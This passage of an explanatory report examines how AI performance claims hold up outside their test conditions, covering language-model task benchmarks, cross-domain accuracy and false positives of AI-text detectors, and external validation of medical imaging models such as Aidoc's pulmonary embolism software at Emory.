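Such results are hard to compare because the grading changes with the task. A physics answer needs one correct set of numbers, while a research plan has to satisfy an expert on many points. Epoch's October test allows a more informative comparison because the same organization judged both clearly defined and open-ended tasks. The models did better on the clearly defined ones, such as coding and data analysis, which supports the explanation.

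Checkability cannot be the whole explanation. Software is checkable, yet in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a test on private code from real companies, the best agent succeeded in only 38.8 percent of its attempts. The test has just ten tasks, but it suggests that unfamiliar local rules matter even in checkable fields. Originality may matter too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) asked models to invent a training method that would produce a measurable gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

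There is also some evidence that the gap is closing. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's work rose from 65 to 82 percent between the October and November reports, though this is only a rough measure of progress because Epoch's selection of tasks can change. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

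Naam (2026) disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, benchmark-based estimates of the length of task models can finish are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and he finds that the discrepancy is growing. But he converts index scores into task lengths, so some of the discrepancy may come from the conversion.

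Models are probably improving at both kinds of task, but the gap in performance between them could be growing, shrinking or staying the same. One round of rejected papers and one month's improvement at Epoch aren't enough to show a trend. Finding out how the gap is changing would require repeated tests of both kinds, with fixed tasks and human scores for comparison.

### From new problems to a whole profession

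OpenAI could truthfully advertise that GPT-6 Astra, with web search, gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. It could add that it expects similar results on other calculations that adapt published methods. But these results would not show that the model does a theoretical physicist's job. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist must first construct theories, ask the right questions about them and turn those questions into calculations. In their experience, which they acknowledge they can't quantify, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard.

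Most jobs also involve more than one kind of task, and errors accumulate when one task depends on another. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time, independently, it completes 20 steps without an error only 54 percent of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them. To support a claim about a whole job, a developer should therefore test the model on whole pieces of work and count the corrections people had to make.

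A claim that a model "can" do a task leaves out how often it succeeds. OpenAI advertises that Astra can update customer records and organize a calendar, and reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Both statements may be true, but a customer who reads only the first will probably expect the model to succeed more often than it did on the test.

To support a claim about a model's performance in an industry, a developer needs to test it on a sample of that industry's work. Kan and colleagues left government and real estate out of their test because they wanted to track the fields where the most advanced models matter most. That is sensible for comparing such models, but a good score on the test is no evidence of how well a model does estate agents' work. Similarly, 300 successful tasks from one law firm would not support a claim about lawyers' work in general.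 The developer would need tasks from many firms, including dull and badly specified tasks, and would have to let people at those firms decide whether the results were good enough to use.

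## Cross-domain tests of detectors for AI-generated content

Companies often train detectors of AI-generated text on particular genres and generators but advertise them for any kind of writing, as Workado did. Outsiders can check such a claim fairly easily, because they can generate as much AI text as they like and collect human text written before the technology existed. In these tests, some detectors fail when the genre changes, while others make almost no mistakes across six genres.

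### How a trained detector works

Most trained text detectors start from an *encoder*, a language model such as RoBERTa or BERT that has learned general patterns of language, for example by guessing hidden words. The encoder turns a passage into a list of numbers. The developer adds a small layer that converts this list into a score between 0 and 1, then trains the whole model on labelled passages to score AI text high and human text low. The detector flags any passage that scores above a threshold. Training rewards any cue that separates the two sets of passages, even if it is unrelated to who wrote them.

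Other detectors feed measurable features, such as sentence length and punctuation, into an ordinary statistical classifier. Another approach needs no labelled examples and relies on *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a passage's words are according to a language model. If the model had given every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. AI text usually has lower perplexity than human text, because language models tend to produce likely words.

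To study transfer, researchers train a separate copy of a detector on each source, test every copy on every source and put the results in a grid. The cells on the diagonal are in-domain tests and the rest are cross-domain tests. Unlike leave-one-dataset-out testing, a grid shows how well a detector trained on a single source works on each of the others. Researchers can also control for the difficulty of the test texts by comparing detectors on the same texts.

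### A benchmark with two corpora

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, March 2026) benchmarks several kinds of detector on two collections of answers to questions. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and ELI5 pairs answers from a Reddit forum with those of Mistral-7B, a small open model. AI answers tend to be longer, so the researchers matched the lengths to within 20 percent to keep detectors from relying on length. The table gives AUCs for some of the detectors.

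| Detector | Trained and tested on HC3 | Trained on HC3, tested on ELI5 | Trained and tested on ELI5 | Trained on ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.994 | 0.908 |
| DeBERTa, a newer encoder | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |
| XGBoost, a classifier using over 60 features | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| Random forest, a classifier using 22 features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |

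Every trained detector did worse on the corpus it wasn't trained on. Baidya et al. summarise the losses as 5 to 30 AUC points (hundredths of AUC) for every family of detectors, but their detailed results vary more widely. RoBERTa lost only about 3 points in each direction, while the random forest lost 33 points when trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3, which left it not far above chance.

Perplexity gave steadier results. With GPT-2 Small as the language model, its AUC was 0.910 on HC3 and 0.907 on ELI5, without any training on either corpus. XGBoost scored far higher in-domain but slightly lower after transfer, a reversal that a buyer comparing only in-domain scores would have missed.

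The causes of the losses are hard to separate because the corpora differ in both their questions and their AI generators. The genres may also differ less than they appear to, since about 69 percent of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5's. Differences in how the two collections were compiled and cleaned could therefore account for some of the loss.

Baidya and colleagues also ran their HC3-trained detectors on text from five generators absent from training. On HC3 questions, RoBERTa's AUC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. On ELI5 questions, DeBERTa's AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.61, whichever model had written the answers. They conclude that a new domain is harder for detectors than a new generator.

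The researchers had expected generators whose writing was more distant from ChatGPT's, as measured in DeBERTa's internal representations, to be harder to detect. Instead, the more distant generators tended to be easier to detect, though the correlation was mostly too weak to rule out chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector will work on text just because that text is close to the training data. This agrees with the theory, in which a small divergence between domains guarantees little unless a single rule classifies text well in both.

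### Transfer depends on direction

A detector may transfer well from one genre to another but badly in reverse. For *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 human-written Chinese texts from news, law, question answering, encyclopedias and literature. They used six language models to produce about 240,000 variants, some wholly or almost wholly machine-written and others mixing human and machine writing. They then trained a Chinese detector on one domain at a time and tested each version on all five.

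The version of the detector trained on news was 86 to 89 percent accurate on every other domain. The version trained on questions and answers averaged 79.9 percent on the other domains and fell to 61.8 percent on law. The training source seems to be the problem rather than the difficulty of legal texts, because law was typically the easiest domain for the 17 ready-made detectors in the same study. Literature was the hardest domain for detectors trained on other domains, which averaged 78.2 percent accuracy on it, but a detector trained on literature averaged 85.4 percent on the other domains.

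These figures are favourable estimates. For every cell of the grid, Yang and colleagues used the labelled test texts to choose the threshold that maximised sensitivity minus the false positive rate. A law firm that bought the detector would have to collect its own labelled texts to do the same.

A second Chinese study, *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026), kept the generator fixed and changed only the domain. Detectors again transferred unevenly, but training on questions and answers often worked better than training on film reviews. Both studies took their human answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, so nearly the same training text looks poor in one grid and good in the other. The results are compatible because the first grid has no film reviews and the second has no law. A detector's average across a grid depends on which genres the researchers included, so a seller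 who quotes such an average should name those genres.

In C-HAT-Bench, the ready-made detectors had an average AUC 12 percent lower on texts that people and models had both contributed to than on machine-written continuations of a short human opening. Many customers will submit mixed texts, such as a report that an employee drafted and a model polished. A seller has to say how much machine involvement counts as "AI-generated" before it can state a detector's accuracy on these texts.

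### Cues that belong to one corpus

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, examined which cues detectors use. They described each text by 30 linguistic features and trained four kinds of classifier on PAN and COLING, two English collections from detection contests. PAN consists of essays, news and fiction, while COLING covers a wider range, including Wikipedia articles and student essays. They applied SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features that contributed to it.

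Detectors trained on PAN relied most on the variety of grammatical word types, while those trained on COLING relied most on the number of paragraphs and how far a file-compression program could shrink the text. The median number of paragraphs was 1 both in the AI texts that the COLING detector caught and in the human texts that it wrongly flagged, but 17 in the human texts that it classified correctly. The detector apparently treated a single block of text as a sign of AI. This shortcut is fragile, because a student can change the number of paragraphs just by pasting an essay without its line breaks.

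The study reports F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. This makes its results look better than they are, because F1 ignores the human texts that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. In the error analysis of 10,000 COLING texts, the detector caught 6,141 of 6,280 AI texts but also flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human ones, a false positive rate of 74 percent. These counts give an F1 of 81 percent, compared with 77 percent for a program that flags every text.

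An XGBoost detector that Pudasaini and colleagues trained on PAN had an F1 of 96.9 percent there but only 67.2 percent on COLING. Detectors trained on COLING scored between 78 and 83 percent on PAN, about the same as on COLING itself. But flagging every text as AI-generated would have scored about 78 percent on PAN, so these figures are weak evidence that the detectors transferred.

The detectors also differed in which new generators they missed. The best PAN-trained detector missed 23 percent of texts by GPT-5.2 but fewer than 1 percent of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING-trained detector missed 3 percent of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18 percent of the Gemini 3 Pro texts. However, it also flags most human writing as AI-generated, so the 3 percent miss rate is weak evidence that it can recognize GPT-5.2's writing.

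On a third collection, a combination of the four PAN-trained classifiers had an average F1 of 94.6 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for the classifier that had scored best on PAN. Flagging every text as AI-generated would have scored about 80 percent, so the combination did transfer to the new collection. Part of the gain may come from classifiers that did worse on PAN but generalized better.

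A larger study, *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026), suggests that no single cue explains the failures. The researchers trained encoder-based detectors on research abstracts, news, product reviews or answers to questions, then tested each one on the other genres with the same generator. In-domain accuracy was nearly perfect, but detectors trained on abstracts fell to as little as 57 percent on news, where guessing would give 50 percent. Because the generator stayed the same, the experiment shows that a change of genre alone can reduce such a detector's accuracy to near chance, which the figures for Workado's detector could not show.

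Xia and colleagues compared the changes in 80 linguistic features with the changes in accuracy. Transfer between genres correlated with the use of the passive voice, which is common in abstracts, but only at about 0.3. With 80 features, about four would pass the usual test of significance by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, no feature remained significant for transfer between genres, although at least 15 did for transfer between generators. Removing one bad cue is therefore unlikely to fix a detector.

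### One threshold, many false positive rates

A detector can rank texts almost perfectly in a new domain and still misclassify many human texts as AI-generated. In the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues, the RoBERTa detector's AUC fell by less than 3 points when it moved from HC3 to ELI5, but its accuracy fell from 97 to 80 percent. Half the test texts were written by humans, and the AI texts had an average score above 0.99, so nearly all the errors must have been false positives. On that assumption, the false positive rate rose from about 6 to 41 percent for RoBERTa and from about 22 to 85 percent for DeBERTa.

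The AI texts still mostly scored higher than the human texts, and AUC measures only this ranking. But the human texts in the new corpus scored higher than those in the old one, and many of them crossed the unchanged threshold.

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) measures this drift. The researchers trained two detectors, RoBERTa and BERT, on human and ChatGPT answers and chose one threshold for each using separate texts from the same collection. In-domain, the average of sensitivity and specificity on ordinary answers was 99.5 percent for RoBERTa and 98.3 percent for BERT. The researchers then ran both detectors on five other kinds of text with the same thresholds.

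| Human text from | Wrongly flagged by RoBERTa | Wrongly flagged by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 51.6% | 9.9% |
| WikiHow, a site of instructions | 49.2% | 6.6% |
| Reddit | 46.1% | 0.9% |
| arXiv, an archive of research papers | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| Peer reviews | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The two detectors had the same training data and nearly the same in-domain score, yet the RoBERTa detector rarely flagged human-written scientific texts but often flagged human-written Wikipedia articles, while the other did roughly the reverse. If an editor ran the RoBERTa detector on 1,000 Wikipedia articles, of which 100 were AI-written, it would flag 89 of the AI articles and 464 of the human ones, so only 16 percent of the flagged articles would be AI-written. On 1,000 arXiv texts with the same share of AI writing, practically all the flagged texts would be AI-written.

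A better detector in the same study added 30 linguistic features to a DeBERTa encoder. Its sensitivity and specificity averaged 86 percent across the five kinds of text, but at the same threshold it flagged 44 percent of the human texts in another large collection as AI-generated. It caught 99.6 percent of answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 82.7 percent in a harder test with the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anyone reporting a detector's performance should therefore name the generators and genres it was tested on.

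Sellers could easily measure false positives in a new genre. Any document from before 2020 was almost certainly written by a person, so a company that wants to sell a detector to law firms could run it on a few hundred old legal documents. By the 3/*n* rule, no flags on 300 independent documents would support a false positive rate below about 1 percent. If the detector flagged too many, the company could raise the threshold for that genre, then test the detector on new AI-written legal text to see how much detection it had lost. Old documents are an imperfect sample of what people write today, but testing on them is much better than not testing.

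### Commercial detectors that held up

The strongest evidence for claims that detectors work across domains comes from tests of commercial products. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. They had four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each passage. They tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa model trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

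| Detector | Human text flagged, threshold tuned for each genre | Human text flagged, threshold of 0.5 | AI text missed, threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 to 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.3 to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0 to 2.2% | 0.1% | 2.7 to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0 to 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.3 to 2.9% |
| Open RoBERTa model | 31 to 78% | 95% | 0.5 to 1.8% |

The ranges in the second column cover the six genres, and those in the last column cover the four generators. The researchers tuned the thresholds on the test texts, so the open model's 78 percent for news was its result under favourable conditions. At fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the model labelled 90 to 98 percent of human passages overall as AI-generated. Its low rate of missed AI text doesn't show that it can distinguish AI text from human text, because it flagged almost everything.

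Pangram's best threshold varied greatly, from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, but this hardly mattered because its scores for human and AI text barely overlapped. A shift in scores causes many errors only when it moves many texts across the threshold in use. Originality.ai was more sensitive to the choice of threshold. With tuned thresholds, it missed at most 4.5 percent of AI text in any genre, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 37 percent of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

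Jabarian and Imas suggest that an organisation choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, and set each detector's threshold to stay below it. Buyers can then compare how much AI text each detector misses. Under a cap of 0.5 percent, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text.

The open model's failure is more likely due to old training data than to RoBERTa itself, since another RoBERTa detector transferred best in the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues. Qing and colleagues retrained a similar detector on Chinese text from seven recent generators, and its AUC for academic writing by GPT-4o rose from 0.50 to 0.96. But when they retrained it only on recent questions and answers and tested it on another question-and-answer dataset, its AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.82 for ChatGPT's answers and only from 0.64 to 0.65 for an older model's.

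Epoch AI found similar results with the product versions available in June 2026. It tested them on 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and 297 passages that three recent models wrote from short prompts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. No product missed more than two of the AI passages. Detection rates fell when the AI text imitated a given author, so even the best products' results on plain AI text do not apply to all AI text.

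In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, a false positive rate of 10 percent for that genre. In Jabarian and Imas's earlier test, the product flagged only about 0.3 percent of novel excerpts. The product versions may have differed, and Jabarian and Imas used novels from before 2000, while Epoch AI used short fiction by well-known authors. "Tested on fiction" may therefore describe the tested domain too vaguely.

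The perfect scores also have margins of error. If the 495 passages were independent, finding no false positives among them would put the upper limit on the false positive rate at about 0.6 percent. But the passages came from only 99 authors, and passages by the same author may be alike. It is safer to count authors, which gives an upper limit of about 3 percent on the share of such authors whom a detector would wrongly flag.

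Detectors can also be less reliable on short texts. In Jabarian and Imas's study of passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged up to 2.5 percent of human-written passages in a single genre, and GPTZero missed far more AI text than in longer passages. Pudasaini and colleagues also found that errors were common in very short texts, which have too few words for stable features. A seller of a detector for social media posts shouldn't quote results for 500-word passages.

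These tests are weaker evidence of generalization than of accuracy, because outsiders do not know the products' full training data. Jabarian and Imas took their human passages from public collections, such as Amazon and Yelp reviews, that a detector company might also have trained on. This uncertainty hardly matters to a customer checking ordinary English reviews or news, but it matters a great deal to one checking Chinese contracts.

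### Non-native writers of English

The best-known example of false accusations is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Many of the detectors relied on perplexity, which is low when text is predictable, and people who write in a second language tend to use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary.

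Later work suggests that this bias is avoidable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test taken in many countries, and found nearly perfect accuracy with no bias against non-native speakers. Their training data included the population they tested, so products trained on other data may still be biased. Jabarian and Imas, like Epoch AI, reported results by genre and generator rather than by the writers' first language, so a seller cannot use their low false positive rates as evidence that its detector is fair to people writing in a second language.

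### Images, audio and video

Detectors of fake images, audio and video also lose accuracy outside familiar test sets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested them on material that circulated online in 2024. Compared with older benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Commercial detectors and open-source ones retrained on part of the new material did better, but neither group matched forensic analysts.

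The older benchmarks contained mostly fakes from earlier generation methods, while the new material came from many websites and dozens of languages. Because these differences occurred together, the test can't show which one reduced detector performance the most. The new material is still closer to what a newsroom would submit than a held-out split of an old benchmark is. A company that advertises a detector to newsrooms should test it on recent fakes from the places where journalists find them. It should also test the detector on genuine recordings from the same places, because a false alarm could lead an editor to reject real evidence.

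## Medical imaging models in hospitals that did not supply their training data

Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and working habits, and a company that sells a medical imaging model to all of them implies that these differences don't matter much. Researchers have therefore tested many models at hospitals that did not supply training data, using patients' scans with reliable diagnoses. Most models did worse there, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot.

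### Reviews of external validation

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms. Seventy did worse on the external data. About a quarter did substantially worse, with AUC falling by at least 0.10.

The drop in 70 of 86 scores is strong evidence that changing hospitals has a real effect, since chance alone would lower only about half of them. Some of the loss would probably occur anywhere, though, because developers tend to publish the version of a model with the best internal score, and the best of several scores is usually a little lucky. Outside data can also make a model look better than it is. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports that one of the outside datasets, a public collection of breast ultrasound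 images, contained very straightforward cases.

Later reviews found smaller losses, but in far fewer models. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, screened 318 papers and excluded 211 because they had no external validation. Only six met all the criteria. The median loss of AUC was about 0.03, based on only four models because the other two studies reported different measures.

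*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reviews models for a cancer of the eye. Some of these performed as well or better outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. The last two rows of the table come from this review, and the others come from Suleman and colleagues.

| Task | Measure | Internal test | External test |
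|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures of the neck, on CT scans | Specificity | 94% | 70% |
| Prostate cancer, on MRI scans | AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Bone metastases, on CT scans | Accuracy | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| COVID-19 or influenza, on CT scans | AUC | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Small melanomas, on photographs of the retina | AUC | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Moles in the eye that will become melanomas, on several kinds of image | AUC | 0.864 | 0.931 |

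The model for small melanomas kept its AUC in the external test, but its sensitivity fell from 100 to 80 percent and its specificity rose from 74 to 81 percent. The external test had only 53 images, so these figures are rough. The rise from 0.864 to 0.931 in the last row may mean that the second hospital's patients were easier to tell apart.

External tests are also rare in research on Parkinson's disease. For *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) deliberately sampled the most cited work, but only 20 of the 264 studies included an external test. Many of these studies used voice recordings or movement sensors instead of images. Performance fell in eight of the ten studies that allowed a comparison, about the same share as in the 2022 review. A model that has only been tested internally will therefore probably perform worse at a new hospital, but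 its developer can't predict from these reviews how much worse.

### Shortcuts that identify the hospital

The best-known explanation for large losses in performance comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's 42,396 images but 1.2 percent of the NIH's 112,120.

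This difference makes the hospital a predictor of pneumonia. About 91 percent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20 percent of the images without it. A program that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUC of about 0.86. The networks could easily have learned this rule, because a network trained to identify an image's hospital was right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

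The model that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospital network. To check the explanation, the researchers drew new training samples that varied only in the two hospitals' relative rates of pneumonia. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on Indiana's images as on new images from the original hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the AUC rose on the original hospitals' images but not on Indiana's.

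Developers often pool data from several hospitals to make a model more general, and Suleman and colleagues found smaller drops in performance in models trained that way. But the pneumonia study showed that if the disease is much more common at one of the hospitals, pooling can raise the internal score without making the model better at detecting the disease, and a held-out split of the pooled data will not reveal this. Zech and colleagues could not fully assess which other differences between the hospitals contributed to the drop in performance.

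### Scanners and protocols

A hospital's imaging protocol sets the radiation dose, slice thickness and other details of a CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-ray slices. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, digitally altered these details in 21 public chest scans containing 126 nodules (small growths in the lung).

The model found 57 nodules in the original scans, but only 33 when Soliman averaged neighbouring slices to imitate slices 5 millimetres thick. Averaging blends a small nodule with the air-filled lung above and below it, so the nodule stands out less. The model found five fewer nodules than in the original scans when slices were about 3 millimetres thick, and four or five fewer with added noise, which imitates a lower dose.

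The study is better evidence that slice thickness matters than of how much it matters for a commercial product. The model found only 57 of 126 nodules in unaltered scans, which is surprisingly poor. The scans in its training collection, LUNA16, came from the same public database that Soliman used, so the test scans should have resembled the training data. The low score may reflect a problem in how the images reached the model.

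A new hospital usually differs from the training hospital in more than its scanner. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a model from Duke University that classifies the edge of a breast mass, a feature that helps show whether the mass is cancer. Its AUC for this task was 0.95 at Duke, 0.63 at Emory University and 0.70 on images from iCAD, a software company.

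The Duke and Emory data differed in at least three ways. Most of Duke's test images came from GE machines, while all of Emory's came from Hologic machines. Only 17 of Emory's 103 images showed masses with spiky edges, which are often cancers. A single radiologist had labelled Duke's training images, while Emory's labels came from the records of routine examinations. If radiologists disagree about what counts as an indistinct edge, the difference in labelling alone can lower the model's accuracy.

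The drop in performance is less likely to come from a shortcut in the background, because the parts of the image that most influenced the model's answers lay almost entirely within the marked region around the mass at all three sites. Performance fell about as much for two other models trained on the same Duke images. Checking that a model relies on the right part of the image therefore doesn't establish whether its answers will be right at another hospital.

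### Patients and prevalence

Case mix may partly explain why the neck fracture model in the table did worse on outside patients. Its sensitivity was 85 percent internally and 86 percent externally, but its specificity fell by 24 points. The external test used older trauma patients, and Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine or differences in scan quality may have caused the false alarms. The study was also the smallest of their six, with 50 patients who had fractures and 50 who did not.

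As with the leaf app, fewer of a medical model's warnings are correct where the disease is rarer. A document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, summarises the company Aidoc's test of a 2025 version of its software for flagging unexpected blood clots in the lungs. About half of the 498 test scans contained a clot, the sensitivity was 91.7 percent and the specificity was 91.4 percent. With that mix of scans, about 91 percent of flags are correct. However, the summary gives a positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) of only 22.2 percent, which implies a calculation for patients of whom roughly one in 40 has a clot. The lower figure is much closer to what a radiologist would experience with routine scans.

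### Two cleared products at Emory

In September 2026, researchers at Emory reported one of the largest tests of such software in ordinary use. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi et al., 2026) evaluated two Aidoc products that check CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. The first is for scans that doctors order because they suspect a clot. The second is for routine scans ordered for other reasons, in which a radiologist concentrating on something else may overlook a clot. Both alert the radiologist to suspicious scans, and the radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

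The products ran automatically at Emory's 17 facilities between April 2023 and April 2025. The researchers analysed 30,678 scans for suspected clots and 37,191 routine scans of the chest or abdomen. There were too many scans to reread, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the diagnosis from each radiologist's written report. They refined its instructions on 300 reports and tested it on 200 others, where it was 97 percent accurate.

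The table compares the results with Aidoc's own tests for the FDA's 2022 clearances.

| | First product, clearance | First product, Emory | Second product, clearance | Second product, Emory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 499 | 30,678 | 159 | 37,191 |
| Share with a clot | 43% | 10.7% | 49% | 1.2% |
| **Sensitivity** | 94.9% | 86.8% | 89.7% | 73.5% |
| **Specificity** | 94.0% | 99.1% | 90.1% | 99.8% |

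Mansuri and colleagues give the first product's cleared specificity as 94.04 percent in their introduction but 90.1 percent in their discussion. The FDA's summary for that product, republished by the consultancy Innolitics as *BriefCase* (2022), confirms the 94.04 percent figure. The 90.1 percent figure is the second product's specificity, according to that product's own summary from the FDA (2022). The first product's specificity was therefore about 5 points higher at Emory than at clearance, not 9.

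Both products had lower sensitivity but higher specificity at Emory than in their clearance figures, so they missed more clots but raised fewer false alarms. If the first product had matched its clearance figures, it would have caught about 3,110 of the 3,279 clots and raised about 1,630 false alarms. It caught about 2,850 and raised about 240, which is about 260 more missed clots and about 1,400 fewer false alarms. By the same calculation, the second product missed 74 more clots and raised about 70 false alarms instead of 3,600.

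A higher threshold would lower sensitivity and raise specificity in this way. Aidoc had tested the first product at two other settings for the 2022 clearance, and at one of them it had a sensitivity of 86.5 percent and a specificity of 98.3 percent, close to Emory's results. Mansuri and colleagues don't state which setting Emory used. If it was that one, the product did about as well at Emory as Aidoc had reported to the FDA, and the 8-point fall is not a failure to generalize. The second product's results are harder to explain this way, because its 2022 clearance covered a single setting and even the most specific setting of the 2025 version had a sensitivity of 87.1 percent.

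Mansuri and colleagues also could not verify that Emory ran the software version Aidoc had tested for clearance. The FDA cleared a retrained version of the first product in July 2024 and a new version of the second in February 2025, both within the study period, so the results may combine several versions. They also warn that Aidoc used selected scans from different patients, and they call the comparison illustrative. For example, Aidoc tested the second product in 2022 on chest scans from Philips and Toshiba machines at three sites, whereas Emory's routine scans included abdominal ones, which usually show only the lower part of the lungs.

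It is unclear whether Emory was an outside hospital for these products. Aidoc described the first product's test scans as distinct "in time or center" from its training scans, so they could include scans taken at the training hospitals in a different period. Mansuri and colleagues don't state whether any of Emory's scans were in the training data.

### Errors in the labels

The radiologists at Emory saw the software's flags before they wrote the reports that the study used as the correct answers. If a flag led a radiologist to report a subtle clot they would otherwise have missed, the study would count that clot as a success for the software. Clots that both the software and the radiologist missed don't appear in the results. Mansuri and colleagues therefore think this bias most likely favours the products.

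Mistakes by the language model could have the opposite effect, because when a condition is rare, small errors in labelling patients without it can greatly distort a model's measured sensitivity. Suppose the language model wrongly recorded a clot in just 1 percent of the 27,400 or so reports without one. That would create about 270 false clots, and if the first product correctly ignored them, the study would count them as misses. With the false clots removed, the product's sensitivity would be about 95 percent, the same as at clearance. There is no evidence of that error rate, and the researchers found consistent trends in 500 hand-labelled cases, but a test of 200 reports is too small to rule it out.

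Follow-up scans make it less likely that labelling errors explain the second product's low sensitivity of 73.5 percent. Some patients had a dedicated scan for clots within 30 days of the routine one. These scans confirmed 61 of the clots that radiologists had reported as definite or possible on the routine scan, and the software had flagged 42 of the 61, or 69 percent. Doctors order such follow-up scans for selected patients, so 69 percent is not a fair estimate of the software's sensitivity for all patients.

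The researchers also excluded 24 percent of the 40,490 scans for suspected clots because the radiologist had been unsure about the diagnosis or had described the image quality as inadequate. Aidoc had likewise excluded technically inadequate scans from its test. Excluding these scans is reasonable, since nobody knows the right answers for many of them, but the hospital's software processes them too. Anyone who bases a claim on either test should say that it applies to scans of adequate quality.

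### A different mix of clots

The first product's sensitivity depended heavily on where the clot was. A saddle embolus, which straddles the point where the main lung artery divides, is large and hard to miss. The arteries then branch into lobar, segmental and subsegmental arteries, each narrower than the last.

These sensitivities can be used to predict how the product would do at other hospitals. The two hospitals in the table are invented, but Mansuri and colleagues measured the sensitivities.

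| Location of the clot | Sensitivity | Share of clots at hospital A | Share of clots at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle | 99.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Main or lobar arteries | 91.2% | 50% | 20% |
| Segmental arteries | 82.3% | 30% | 40% |
| Subsegmental arteries | 72.9% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall sensitivity** | | **87.5%** | **80.3%** |

At hospital A, the software finds 0.10 × 99.3 + 0.50 × 91.2 + 0.30 × 82.3 + 0.10 × 72.9, or 87.5 percent, of the clots. With hospital B's shares, the sum is 80.3 percent. The software has the same sensitivity to each kind of clot at both hospitals, but it misses about 13 percent of the clots at A and 20 percent at B. A hospital could resemble B if its scanners reveal very small clots or if it refers its sickest patients elsewhere.

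This is the reweighting described earlier for the leaf app, and it also assumes that a subsegmental clot is as hard to find at one hospital as at another. Besides location, detection varied with the clot's age and with strain on the heart. The product found 89.7 percent of acute clots but 65.3 percent of older ones, and 95.2 percent of clots in patients whose hearts showed signs of strain but 82.2 percent in the others. A hospital with many older clots could therefore get a worse result than its mix of clot locations suggests.

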